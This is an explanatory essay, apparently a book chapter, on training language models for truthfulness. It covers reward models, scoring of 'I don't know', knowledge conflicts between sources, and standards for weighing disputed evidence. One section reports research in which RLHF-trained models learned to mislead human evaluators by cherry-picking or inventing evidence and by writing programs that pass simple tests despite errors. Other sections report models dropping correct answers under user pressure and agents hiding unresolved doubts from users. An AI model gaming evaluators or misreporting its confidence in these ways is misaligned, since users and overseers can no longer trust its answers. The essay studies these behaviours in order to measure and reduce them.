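Further training could teach the model to correct some of these errors or to admit that it doesn't know. Whether it does so depends on what the developers reward.

To train a reward model, they usually show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

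fits the raters' choices. (The function σ is the one that turned a probe's total into a probability.) Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. The wrong answer's score will end up about 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.7, and an assistant trained on these scores will become more likely to give confident wrong answers. Truth affects the scores only through its effect on the raters.

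A reward model can still be more accurate than a typical rater. It learns from many people's ratings, so careless mistakes partly cancel out, as in a majority vote, but preferences that most raters share remain.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that assertive wording produces such a preference. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure. Some crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, others gave each text an overall score, and the researchers carefully checked a sample.

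The crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors, and they overlooked more in assertive texts. They thought hesitant texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, perhaps because the hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertive texts got higher overall scores (*r* = 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score far more than a factual error did, so an honest "I don't know" might be penalised more than a mistake.

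Hosking and colleagues offered only preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got similar scores. But this was only one model, and it differed from the others in more than its feedback training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a small version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked.

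For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they simulated a human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. The table shows what changed after training.

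| Task and reward | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task judgements | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. With the reward model based on task judgements, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the passages or invented it, and wrote less readable programs that passed simple tests despite containing errors. Training made whatever earned a high score more frequent, so the models could have learned this without any intention to deceive. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that was almost perfect at detecting a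 model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did no better than chance at detecting these misleading answers.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these figures how often current assistants mislead people. The correct answers also came from people. Groups of three to five readers had established the answers to the questions, and others had written the tests for the programs. These people were more reliable than the evaluators mainly because they weren't rushed.

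According to *KARL* (2026), researchers have since moved from ratings towards rewards for outcomes that a program or another model can check.

### Who checks the checker?

A checker for long answers usually splits an answer into individual claims, searches for relevant documents and has a language model decide whether the documents support each claim. One such checker, SAFE, appeared in 2024. When it disagreed with human annotators, a review often found that SAFE was right.

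This is good evidence that the annotators made mistakes, and that a machine can sometimes supply better labels than they do. But someone had to judge who was right in each disagreement, and both SAFE and the annotators were measured against that person's verdicts. If that person relied on the same web pages as SAFE, an error on those pages would have counted in SAFE's favour. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal claims that SAFE and the annotators both got wrong.

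*FactAlign* (2024) used a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google, and compared it with the original. The two checkers' counts of supported claims per answer were highly correlated (0.93), as were their counts of unsupported claims (0.82). This is limited evidence that the checkers agree, because both could find three unsupported claims in the same answer without picking the same three. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims of both kinds, which alone would produce some correlation. Trusting the Wikipedia version because it resembles SAFE still means relying on the people who settled SAFE's disagreements with the annotators.

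Mechanical checks can also go wrong, even when a correct answer is available. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose answers were graded by simple rules instead of another language model. The model learned to abstain almost all the time, and their figures imply that it abstained on about 96% of test questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so trying to answer was rarely rewarded.

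### Scoring "I don't know"

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that does not know someone's birthday then does better by guessing a date, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The first scores 60 and the second 70, although the second also gives 30 false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in real models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA,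 but it answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests still have an influence because developers choose and train models to score well on them.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, how much a mistake will cost. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect to score

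p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3 and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 version misprints the middle penalty as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect −0.2 and should abstain. The cautious model with 60 correct answers still scores 60 under this rule, but the guesser falls from 70 to −20.

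The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A wrong guess about an acronym matters little, while a wrong answer about how many people a lift can carry may be dangerous.

In the *Nature* version, the researchers tried the proposal on the full SimpleQA test with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question without and with this technique.

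| Model | Right-or-wrong grading | Stated penalty of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the technique if they scored answers only as right or wrong, but adopt it if they penalised mistakes. The penalty itself explains most of this reversal, since the technique also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted a point for each mistake without telling the models. Stating the penalty did help models that weren't using the technique. For example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 because it abstained more.

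But the models didn't abstain enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have done better by never answering. The scoring rule rewards accurate estimates of how likely an answer is to be right, but it can't supply those estimates.

Large penalties also require a very accurate answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and the penalty is 9, a model that always gave the true answer would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 per question. At a threshold of t = 0.95, the penalty is 19 and the average falls to zero. At any higher threshold, the model would score better by abstaining on every question than by giving the true answers.

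Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. An assistant would have to work out from the context how much a mistake matters. The three categories are also crude. If a model can't give someone's exact birthday, "sometime in autumn" is still a useful answer, but it isn't clear how the rule should score it.

### Rewarding truth in training

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a similar scoring rule to train models. For each question, the model writes several answers, and another language model compares each with a reference answer. A correct answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

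If one answer in a group is correct, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.25, so training makes abstaining more likely on such questions. If two are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25, and training makes abstaining less likely. A right-or-wrong reward gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, so training never favours "I don't know" over a mistake.

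The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of questions. In the second half, the model also received documents from a search.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward with neutral abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
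| **With documents** | | | |
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward with neutral abstention | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward increased both correct and wrong answers, because the model stopped abstaining. The neutral reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings, but produced fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 84.5%, while the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all wrong.

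The best reward for abstaining depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, since rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 gave lower overall scores. But their overall score subtracts one point for each mistake, which corresponds to t = 0.5, and a reward of 0 trains the model for that same threshold. A reward of +0.5 corresponds to t = 0.75. On the test where they compared the rewards, a reward of 0 gave 56.6% correct and 19.4% wrong answers, and +0.5 gave 50.5% and 15.8%. If the score instead subtracts 3 points for each mistake, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 per hundred questions and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6.

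Newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a threshold t and abstaining earns 2t − 1. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale. TIAR adapts to the difficulty of each question without a stated threshold. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains assistants that search for information, estimates how often the model succeeds on each question. Before some adjustments, abstaining earns 0.8 on a question the model gets right 20% of the time but only 0.2 on one it gets right 80% of the time, which discourages the model from giving up on easy questions.

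Long answers are harder to reward because they have no single reference answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that language models are unreliable judges of long texts, while checking every claim against documents is slow and expensive. Rewarding only the share of correct claims would also fail, because a biography that says only "Marie Curie was a physicist" would get full marks. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two ways of training on long answers. One combines claim-by-claim checks with rewards for detail and relevance, and the other checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and gives it a pass or fail.

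A model can also reach a correct answer through false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore adds a reward for each sentence of a model's reasoning that another model judges to be supported by the evidence. When Wei and colleagues added a reward for good reasoning, their best reasoning score rose from 56.6 to 59.1, but the overall truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to 36.1.

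### Claims that this training misses

All of these methods need something to compare an answer with. Wei and colleagues had a reference answer for every training question. Nobody has one for what would have happened to employment if a government had not raised the minimum wage, or for a recent event that no reliable source has covered. A model's habit of abstaining when it is unsure might carry over to such questions. Wei and colleagues trained their models on one set of questions, and the models also made fewer errors on three other sets and on school mathematics. But all of those tests had answer keys, and without one it is hard to tell whether a model abstained on the right questions.

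The problem is worse for long answers, because a checker would need a list of every fact that a good answer should include. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this list as unobservable. It instead rewards the model for stating facts that it learned before this training and that have been checked against evidence. This may help the model use more of what it has learned, but it doesn't reward the model for mentioning important facts it had never learned.

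A model may also fail to learn from a correct label. Suppose it always answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, and the reference answer is January. Every answer in the group then earns −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. To unlearn the mistake, it would first have to answer "January" or "I don't know" sometimes, or see the correct answer in another kind of training. If the reference answer were also July, training would reinforce the mistake as long as the model sometimes gave a different answer.

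People can also err before anyone checks whether a claim is true. Suppose a developer asks labellers to sort claims into facts and opinions. Factual claims go to a checker, while for opinions the assistant should present several views. Only 26% of Mettler and Mondak's respondents called the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old a statement of fact. If five labellers drawn at random from such a group decided by majority vote, they would classify it as an opinion about 89% of the time. The developer would then reward the assistant for presenting the Earth's age as something on which people reasonably differ. A more accurate checker would not prevent this, because the claim would never reach it.

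## What do language models do when sources disagree?

A checker that compares an answer with documents can give a clear verdict only if the documents agree, and often they don't. Researchers use the term *knowledge conflict* for two kinds of contradiction. The documents in a model's input can contradict each other, as when a search about infinite scrolling in web design returns pages for and against it. A document can also contradict what the model learned in training, as when a user uploads a guideline that recommends the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound. A related problem arises when a user disputes the evidence, for example by insisting that scientists are less sure of a climate finding than their report states.

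Which source a model should follow depends on the question. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. That name is the wrong answer if a user asks who holds the office today, even though the passage supports it, but the right answer if the user asks who held the office according to the passage. Researchers must therefore choose which answer counts as correct before scoring a model, and they have made different choices.

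### Documents that contradict each other

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) collected contentious questions, like the one about infinite scrolling, and web pages supporting each side. The models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

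In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same questions to newer models. They measured whether the models' answers reflected the disagreement, not which pages influenced the answers, so their results can't show whether newer models weigh pages better.

Many automatic checkers accept a claim if any one document supports it, and so overlook documents that contradict it. Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim in an answer with each document separately. A claim is *conflicted* if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Their first score is the share of an answer's claims that are conflicted. Their second is the average, over all the claims, of

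d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ and d⁻ are the numbers of documents that support and contradict the claim. Lower scores are better.

Suppose six documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two make an exception for people with severe allergies. The claim "everyone should get vaccinated" is conflicted, with a ratio of 0.25, because two of the eight documents disagree with it. The claim "most people should get vaccinated, but some people with severe allergies should not" isn't conflicted, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it.

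A language model does the labelling. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether there was a conflict in 93% of 2,293 test claims. The researchers examined 50 of its mistakes and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated reference labels.

They then had three models write short reports from 100 sets of conflicting pages. On average, 51% to 54% of a report's claims were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered this share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules raised it for one model, Qwen3-32B, from 54% to 56%.

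These figures don't mean that half of the claims were misleading. The second score was only about 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which implies that roughly 70% or more of the documents that addressed a typical conflicted claim supported it at least in part. Liu and colleagues also treat all documents as equally reliable, so if one page in ten gave the Earth's age as 6,000 years, a report that plainly gave the correct age would contain a conflicted claim.

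The scores also depend on how the labelling model divides an answer into claims. "One study found that cats understand human emotions, and another found that they don't" describes a disagreement, but the labelling model might split it into two claims, each supported by one document and contradicted by another. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why detailed instructions to attribute claims to their sources didn't help.

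Pointing out conflicts to a model made its answers more accurate. Liu and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions, and gave each model ten search results per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer from two options 84.9% of the time. This rose to 86.8% when it was instructed to weigh the evidence, and to 89.0% when it was told which of its claims had conflicting evidence and answered again. Among the 221 questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. Part of the improvement may have come from the second try itself.

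Counting documents can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example from these experiments, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then found several authoritative-looking pages that contradicted this and changed its answer.

### A document that contradicts what a model knows

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on documents that contradict correct answers the models usually give. From 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, the researchers kept the 86 that suited the experiment and that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, another model then wrote documents that confidently argued for a wrong answer.

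In one question, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins, very low blood pressure and inaudible heart sounds. The right response is to drain the fluid around his heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around his lungs. One is a social media post by an invented trauma surgeon, and another is an article with a list of references.

Luo and colleagues treat the exam's answer as correct, so a model does well when it rejects the document's answer. In a multiple-choice version, models read a document, chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. They chose the document's answer more than half the time, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict.

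The models were much better at resisting documents from FaithEval, an earlier test by Ming and colleagues (2025) in which the falsehoods are obvious. But FaithEval's answer key counts the document's answer as correct, because the test measures whether models stick to the text they are given. Training a model to do well on FaithEval would therefore teach it to fail Luo and colleagues' version of the same questions.

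The multiple-choice prompt didn't specify whether the models should rely on the document. It placed a passage above each question, much like a reading-comprehension exercise, so choosing the document's answer isn't clearly a mistake. Leaving the conflict out of the response is harder to defend, since one extra sentence would have warned the reader.

The researchers also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as expanding personal study notes on chest injuries or, with more at stake, updating an emergency department's protocol. They scored whether the model did the task and whether it pointed out the false claim. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse, especially when the stakes were high, but when it did the task, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to mention the error.

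Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The five models rated plausibility themselves, so this partly shows that models don't flag claims they rate as plausible. It is still a failure, because the same models had usually picked the right answer from a list when they saw the question alone. That task is evidently easier for them than spotting a wrong answer in persuasive prose.

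Earlier experiments suggest the same. According to Huang's review, models were more likely to adopt a false answer when a text argued for it coherently than when the text had simply had one name swapped for another.

Luo and colleagues expected a careful model to become more cautious as a document looked more authoritative, because an error would then do more harm. This is debatable, since references and a formal structure are normally some evidence of reliability. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly behaved this way, refusing more often as the documents became more formal. But the formal versions also contained more false details, so the models may not have been reacting to the style at all. Of these 2026 studies, this one comes closest to addressing Wan and colleagues' question about references and tone, but it doesn't settle the question.

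### A user who disputes the evidence

In the US National Climate Assessment, a government report, experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) had 19 models choose the rating for 770 of these findings. The models were small or medium-sized and had publicly available weights, so the results may not apply to leading assistants.

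In some conditions, a user pushed for the rating furthest from the experts' by stating a belief, expressing doubt or claiming that "multiple researchers" agreed with them. The experts' rating always counted as correct, which is reasonable because the user never offered any data. A user who cited a newer study would deserve a different response, but the experiment included no such user.

The researchers also varied how much of the report the model saw. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings when the user appealed to other researchers. Each column adds more of the report to what the model saw in the previous one.

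| Model | Finding only | + evidence | + gaps in the research | + experts' reasons for their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

With no user pressure, Mistral-7B got 52.9% right from the finding alone, so the appeal to other researchers had a very large effect. Evidence helped the two models at the top of the table resist the pressure, but not the two at the bottom, which did worst after reading about the gaps in the research. Reading about what scientists don't know may have made it easier for them to agree with a user who thought the evidence was weak. Mistral-7B got 41% of the ratings wrong even when given the experts' reasons, which usually state the rating explicitly.

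A stable score doesn't necessarily show that a model has resisted pressure to change its answers. The tiny Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to other researchers. But 53.9% of the findings are rated "high", so a model that always answered "high" would score almost the same.

The user's messages also ended with an instruction to rate the finding "accordingly". A model that complied may have been following that instruction without accepting the claim, and it could not add that it disagreed because it could reply only with a letter.

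In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) let models reply freely but gave them no documents. They put 210 questions to 14 models and then challenged the answers with remarks such as "That's completely false", which produced 32,340 replies. They describe how the models reacted, not whether the model or the user should prevail. But on questions of fact, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so a model that dropped its answer after a bare denial was usually dropping a correct one.

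Across all the questions, which also included requests for explanations and advice, models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, modified it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim least often, in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so most often, in 40%. The researchers rarely challenged a false answer to a question of fact, so GPT-5.2's low rate may reflect good judgement of the challenges or a tendency to keep its claims even when they are wrong.

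Models apologised in a third of their replies, but in 59% of those they kept the original claim. They apologised more often when the challenge was more forceful, in 42% of replies to strong challenges compared with 23% for mild ones. A user who reads an apology may think the model has withdrawn a claim that it is repeating.

### Noticing, resolving and reporting

To handle conflicting sources well, a model must detect the conflict, resolve it correctly where the evidence allows, and tell the user about any remaining doubt. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured these abilities separately in agents that search the web and run programs over many steps.

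For each model, they selected difficult questions that it confidently answered incorrectly from memory. The agent then had to find better evidence and abandon its belief, which is the opposite of what Luo and colleagues wanted. The table shows three results.

| Agent and set of questions | Correct answers | Noticing (F1) | Wrong answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 55.2% | 0.90 | 0% |
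| OpenHands with GPT-5, GAIA | 51.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra, BrowseComp | 8.3% | 0.32 | 41.0% |

The noticing score measures how well signs of recognition in the agent's intermediate steps separated these questions from others where it had no confident false belief. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and got more than half of the answers right. But it gave about 52 wrong answers and didn't tell the user about any doubt in any of them. The much weaker Nemotron agent warned users far more often.

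Claude Code didn't mention that the conflict was still open. It may have detected this and left it out, or it may have wrongly concluded that it had settled the matter. The zero for noticing in the second row is also doubtful, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning, and the model may have noticed conflicts in the parts the grader couldn't see. The grader was another language model, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on only 70–72% of a sample.

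Luo and colleagues found more direct evidence that models can notice a conflict without reporting it. In their multiple-choice test, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification meant for the user. Answers that mentioned the conflict were more likely to be correct, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and still chose the false answer.

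The evidence on how models resolve conflicts is the hardest to interpret. Sun and colleagues also gave agents simple questions with two contradictory passages. OpenHands with GPT-5 answered 3.2% correctly, compared with 58.4% when the passages agreed. If one passage was right, picking at random should have given about 50%, so poor judgement is an unlikely explanation. One of the study's grading prompts accepts an answer only if it mentions every reference answer. If the reference answers included those from both passages, an agent that sensibly chose one would have been marked wrong.

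Reporting seems the easiest of the three to change. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of questions, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

But this measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached a warning to every answer would get a perfect score. Suppose an agent is right 23% of the time and warns users about 61% of its wrong answers. If it also warns them about 61% of its right answers, the warnings are useless. If it warns them about only 10% of its right answers, users can learn a lot from the warnings, because about 41% of the answers without a warning are right, compared with 5% of those with one. The published rates don't show how often agents warn users about right answers.

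Tests of how an agent resolves disagreements have the same weakness. An agent that always believed documents would do well on Sun and colleagues' difficult questions, as long as it found the right pages, but would accept every falsehood in Luo and colleagues' test. An agent that always trusted its memory would do the opposite, and one that ignored every user would be unaffected by the pressure in the climate study. A single test could separate good judgement from a bias towards one source only if it mixed correct documents with incorrect ones, and users who have found a real mistake with users who haven't.

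## What standard should a model follow when sources disagree?

Luo and colleagues counted a model as correct when it rejected a false document, while FaithEval scores the same choice as a mistake. A developer needs a standard to decide which behaviour is right. A model could defer to expert consensus, report published views in proportion to their support, weigh the evidence and state a probability, or describe the dispute without taking a side.

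Four claims show how these standards differ. The first, that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism, is false according to settled science but has vocal supporters. The second, that a $15 federal minimum wage would cost many low-paid Americans their jobs, divides economists. The third, that a minister has resigned, is breaking news. Three websites report it, but a news agency with a better record reports that she is still in office. The fourth, "the rich don't pay their fair share of tax", is worded like a factual claim but depends on what counts as fair.

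| Standard | Vaccine | Minimum wage | Minister | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to experts | No | Experts are divided | There are no experts to ask | Experts know the figures, not what is fair |
| Report views by support | Large studies find no link | Gives each camp's findings | Three reports against one | Names who holds each view |
| State a probability | Very unlikely | Perhaps near 50% | 88% or 31%, depending on who copied whom | No sensible number |
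| Take no side | People disagree | Economists disagree | Reports conflict | People disagree |

### Deferring to experts

Experts have usually seen more of the evidence than anyone else and know better how to interpret it. On most technical questions, a model that repeats their consensus will be right more often than one that reasons from a few search results.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts when she can't follow their research. She can watch how well each answers the other's objections, check how many other experts agree with each, look at their qualifications, consider whether either has something to gain, and compare their track records. Track records are useful because a novice can often check a result she couldn't have worked out herself. She may not understand an astronomer's calculations, but she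 can see whether the eclipse happens on the day he predicted.

These tests give a clear answer about the MMR vaccine. The claim that it causes autism spread after a 1998 study of 12 children, whose lead author had received money from a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers. *The Lancet*, which had published the study, retracted it in 2010. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Anders Hviid and colleagues found no increase in autism among those who had received the vaccine.

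A model that defers to experts also needs a rule for when official bodies and researchers disagree. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to reject any link, so whether a model changed its answer would have depended on which organisation it followed.

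Deferring to experts works reasonably well on the minimum wage, because a model that does so will report that there is no consensus. In 2015 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether raising the minimum wage gradually to $15 by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. About a quarter agreed, about a quarter disagreed and the largest group was uncertain. On taxes, experts can supply only part of the answer. Economists can report that in 2022 the top 1% of American taxpayers received about 22% of income and paid about 40% of federal income tax, but they have no special authority on whether that is fair.

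Deferring to experts fails most seriously when the experts are wrong. Until the 1980s most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found evidence that a bacterium caused most of them, but doctors took about a decade to accept it. In 1985, a model that deferred to experts would have told patients the wrong cause, even if its sources had included Marshall and Warren's papers.

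*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an imaginary assistant from 1543, trained on church texts. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the assistant says no because it believes the Pope, it is honest but isn't seeking the truth. To seek the truth, it would have to test what it learned in training against astronomical observations.

The observations supported Copernicus less than this example suggests. His system predicted the positions of the planets little better than the old one did. If the Earth moved, nearby stars should have appeared to shift slightly over the year, and astronomers did not measure such a shift until the 1830s. An assistant that weighed the evidence in 1543 would have had good reason to be unsure whether the Earth moved, though expressing that uncertainty would still have been better than flatly denying that it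 did.

Cases like these show that a model needs some way to detect when a dissenter has good evidence. They don't justify trusting dissenters in general, because most people who reject a scientific consensus are wrong.

### Reporting views by their published support

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so editors often can't settle a dispute by appealing to their own expertise. Wikipedia's *verifiability* policy therefore requires that readers be able to check information against reliable published sources. Its *due weight* rule requires articles to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Articles may omit a view that has almost no support.

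Under these rules, editors who may never agree on whether a claim is true only have to establish who has published it, which they can often do by opening a book. A model that followed the rules would give users sources to check and wouldn't need to claim any insight of its own. On the vaccine, it would report what the large studies found and would not give the dissenters equal space.

But the balance of published findings can differ from the balance of evidence. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley (2009) examined 64 studies of the American minimum wage and concluded that findings of job losses had been more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they found little or no effect on employment. Other economists dispute their conclusion, but if it is right, a model that faithfully summarised the published studies would have exaggerated the job losses.

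The due weight rule also deliberately follows a mistaken consensus until reliable sources change their position. This restriction is sensible for an encyclopedia because some of its editors may push fringe theories, but a patient with an ulcer in 1985 would have wanted to know that a bacterium might be the cause. The rule helps little with breaking news because careful accounts don't exist yet, and counting the early reports can be badly misleading.

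### When sources copy one another

Suppose each of the three websites is right 80% of the time about claims like the minister's resignation, whether the claim is true or false. The news agency is right 90% of the time. Before a model reads any of them, its odds that the minister has resigned are 1 to 1.

A website that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to report a resignation if it happened as if it didn't (0.8 / 0.2), so each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. The agency's denial divides them by 9 (0.9 / 0.1). If all the sources are independent, the odds are

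4 × 4 × 4 / 9 = 7.1,

which is a probability of 88%. If two of the websites simply copied the third, their reports add nothing, and the odds are

4 / 9 = 0.44,

or 31%. The same four reports now make it more likely that the minister is still in office. If only one website copied, the odds are 16 / 9 and the probability is 64%.

A model often won't know whether any of the websites copied. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that two websites copied the third and a 50% chance that none did. The probability that the websites are right is then 41%, which is lower than the midpoint (about 59%) between 88% if none copied and 31% if two did. This is because three websites are more likely to agree with one another and contradict a better source if two copied than if all worked separately, so the reports raise the probability of copying from 50% to 82%.

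In a related argument about experts, Goldman says that a guru's followers add no evidence if they believe whatever he tells them, but a follower who would have rejected some of his false claims does add evidence. Suppose both copying websites check a story before repeating it, and each check independently stops half of the false stories and none of the true ones. Each repetition then doubles the odds that the story is true, so the odds rise from 4/9 to 16/9, a probability of 64%.

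A model can look for signs of copying, such as identical phrases, a shared misspelling or attributions that lead back to the same page. Scholars use shared errors to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from which. Different wording is weak evidence that two sources are independent, because a website can easily rewrite someone else's story.

### Weighing the evidence

This arithmetic is a simple case of the third standard, which is to start with a probability, adjust it for each piece of evidence and tell the user the result. A model that did this well could give the vaccine claim a very low probability without treating it as impossible, and could have taken the bacterial explanation for ulcers seriously before most doctors did. It would also let users decide how much risk to accept, since a probability of 88% may be enough to mention a resignation to a friend but not to publish it.

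But the model is rarely the first to weigh the evidence, and it must decide what to do when experts have reached a different conclusion. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally good judges disagree. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out their equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally accurate in the past, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers.

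In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the *equal weight view*. Before considering the disputed question, you should estimate how likely you are to be right if you and the other person disagree. If you do disagree, you should keep to that estimate, which is 50% for two equally good judges. Elga argues that otherwise you could treat every disagreement as evidence of the other person's mistakes, and might eventually conclude that you were the better judge without checking who was right.

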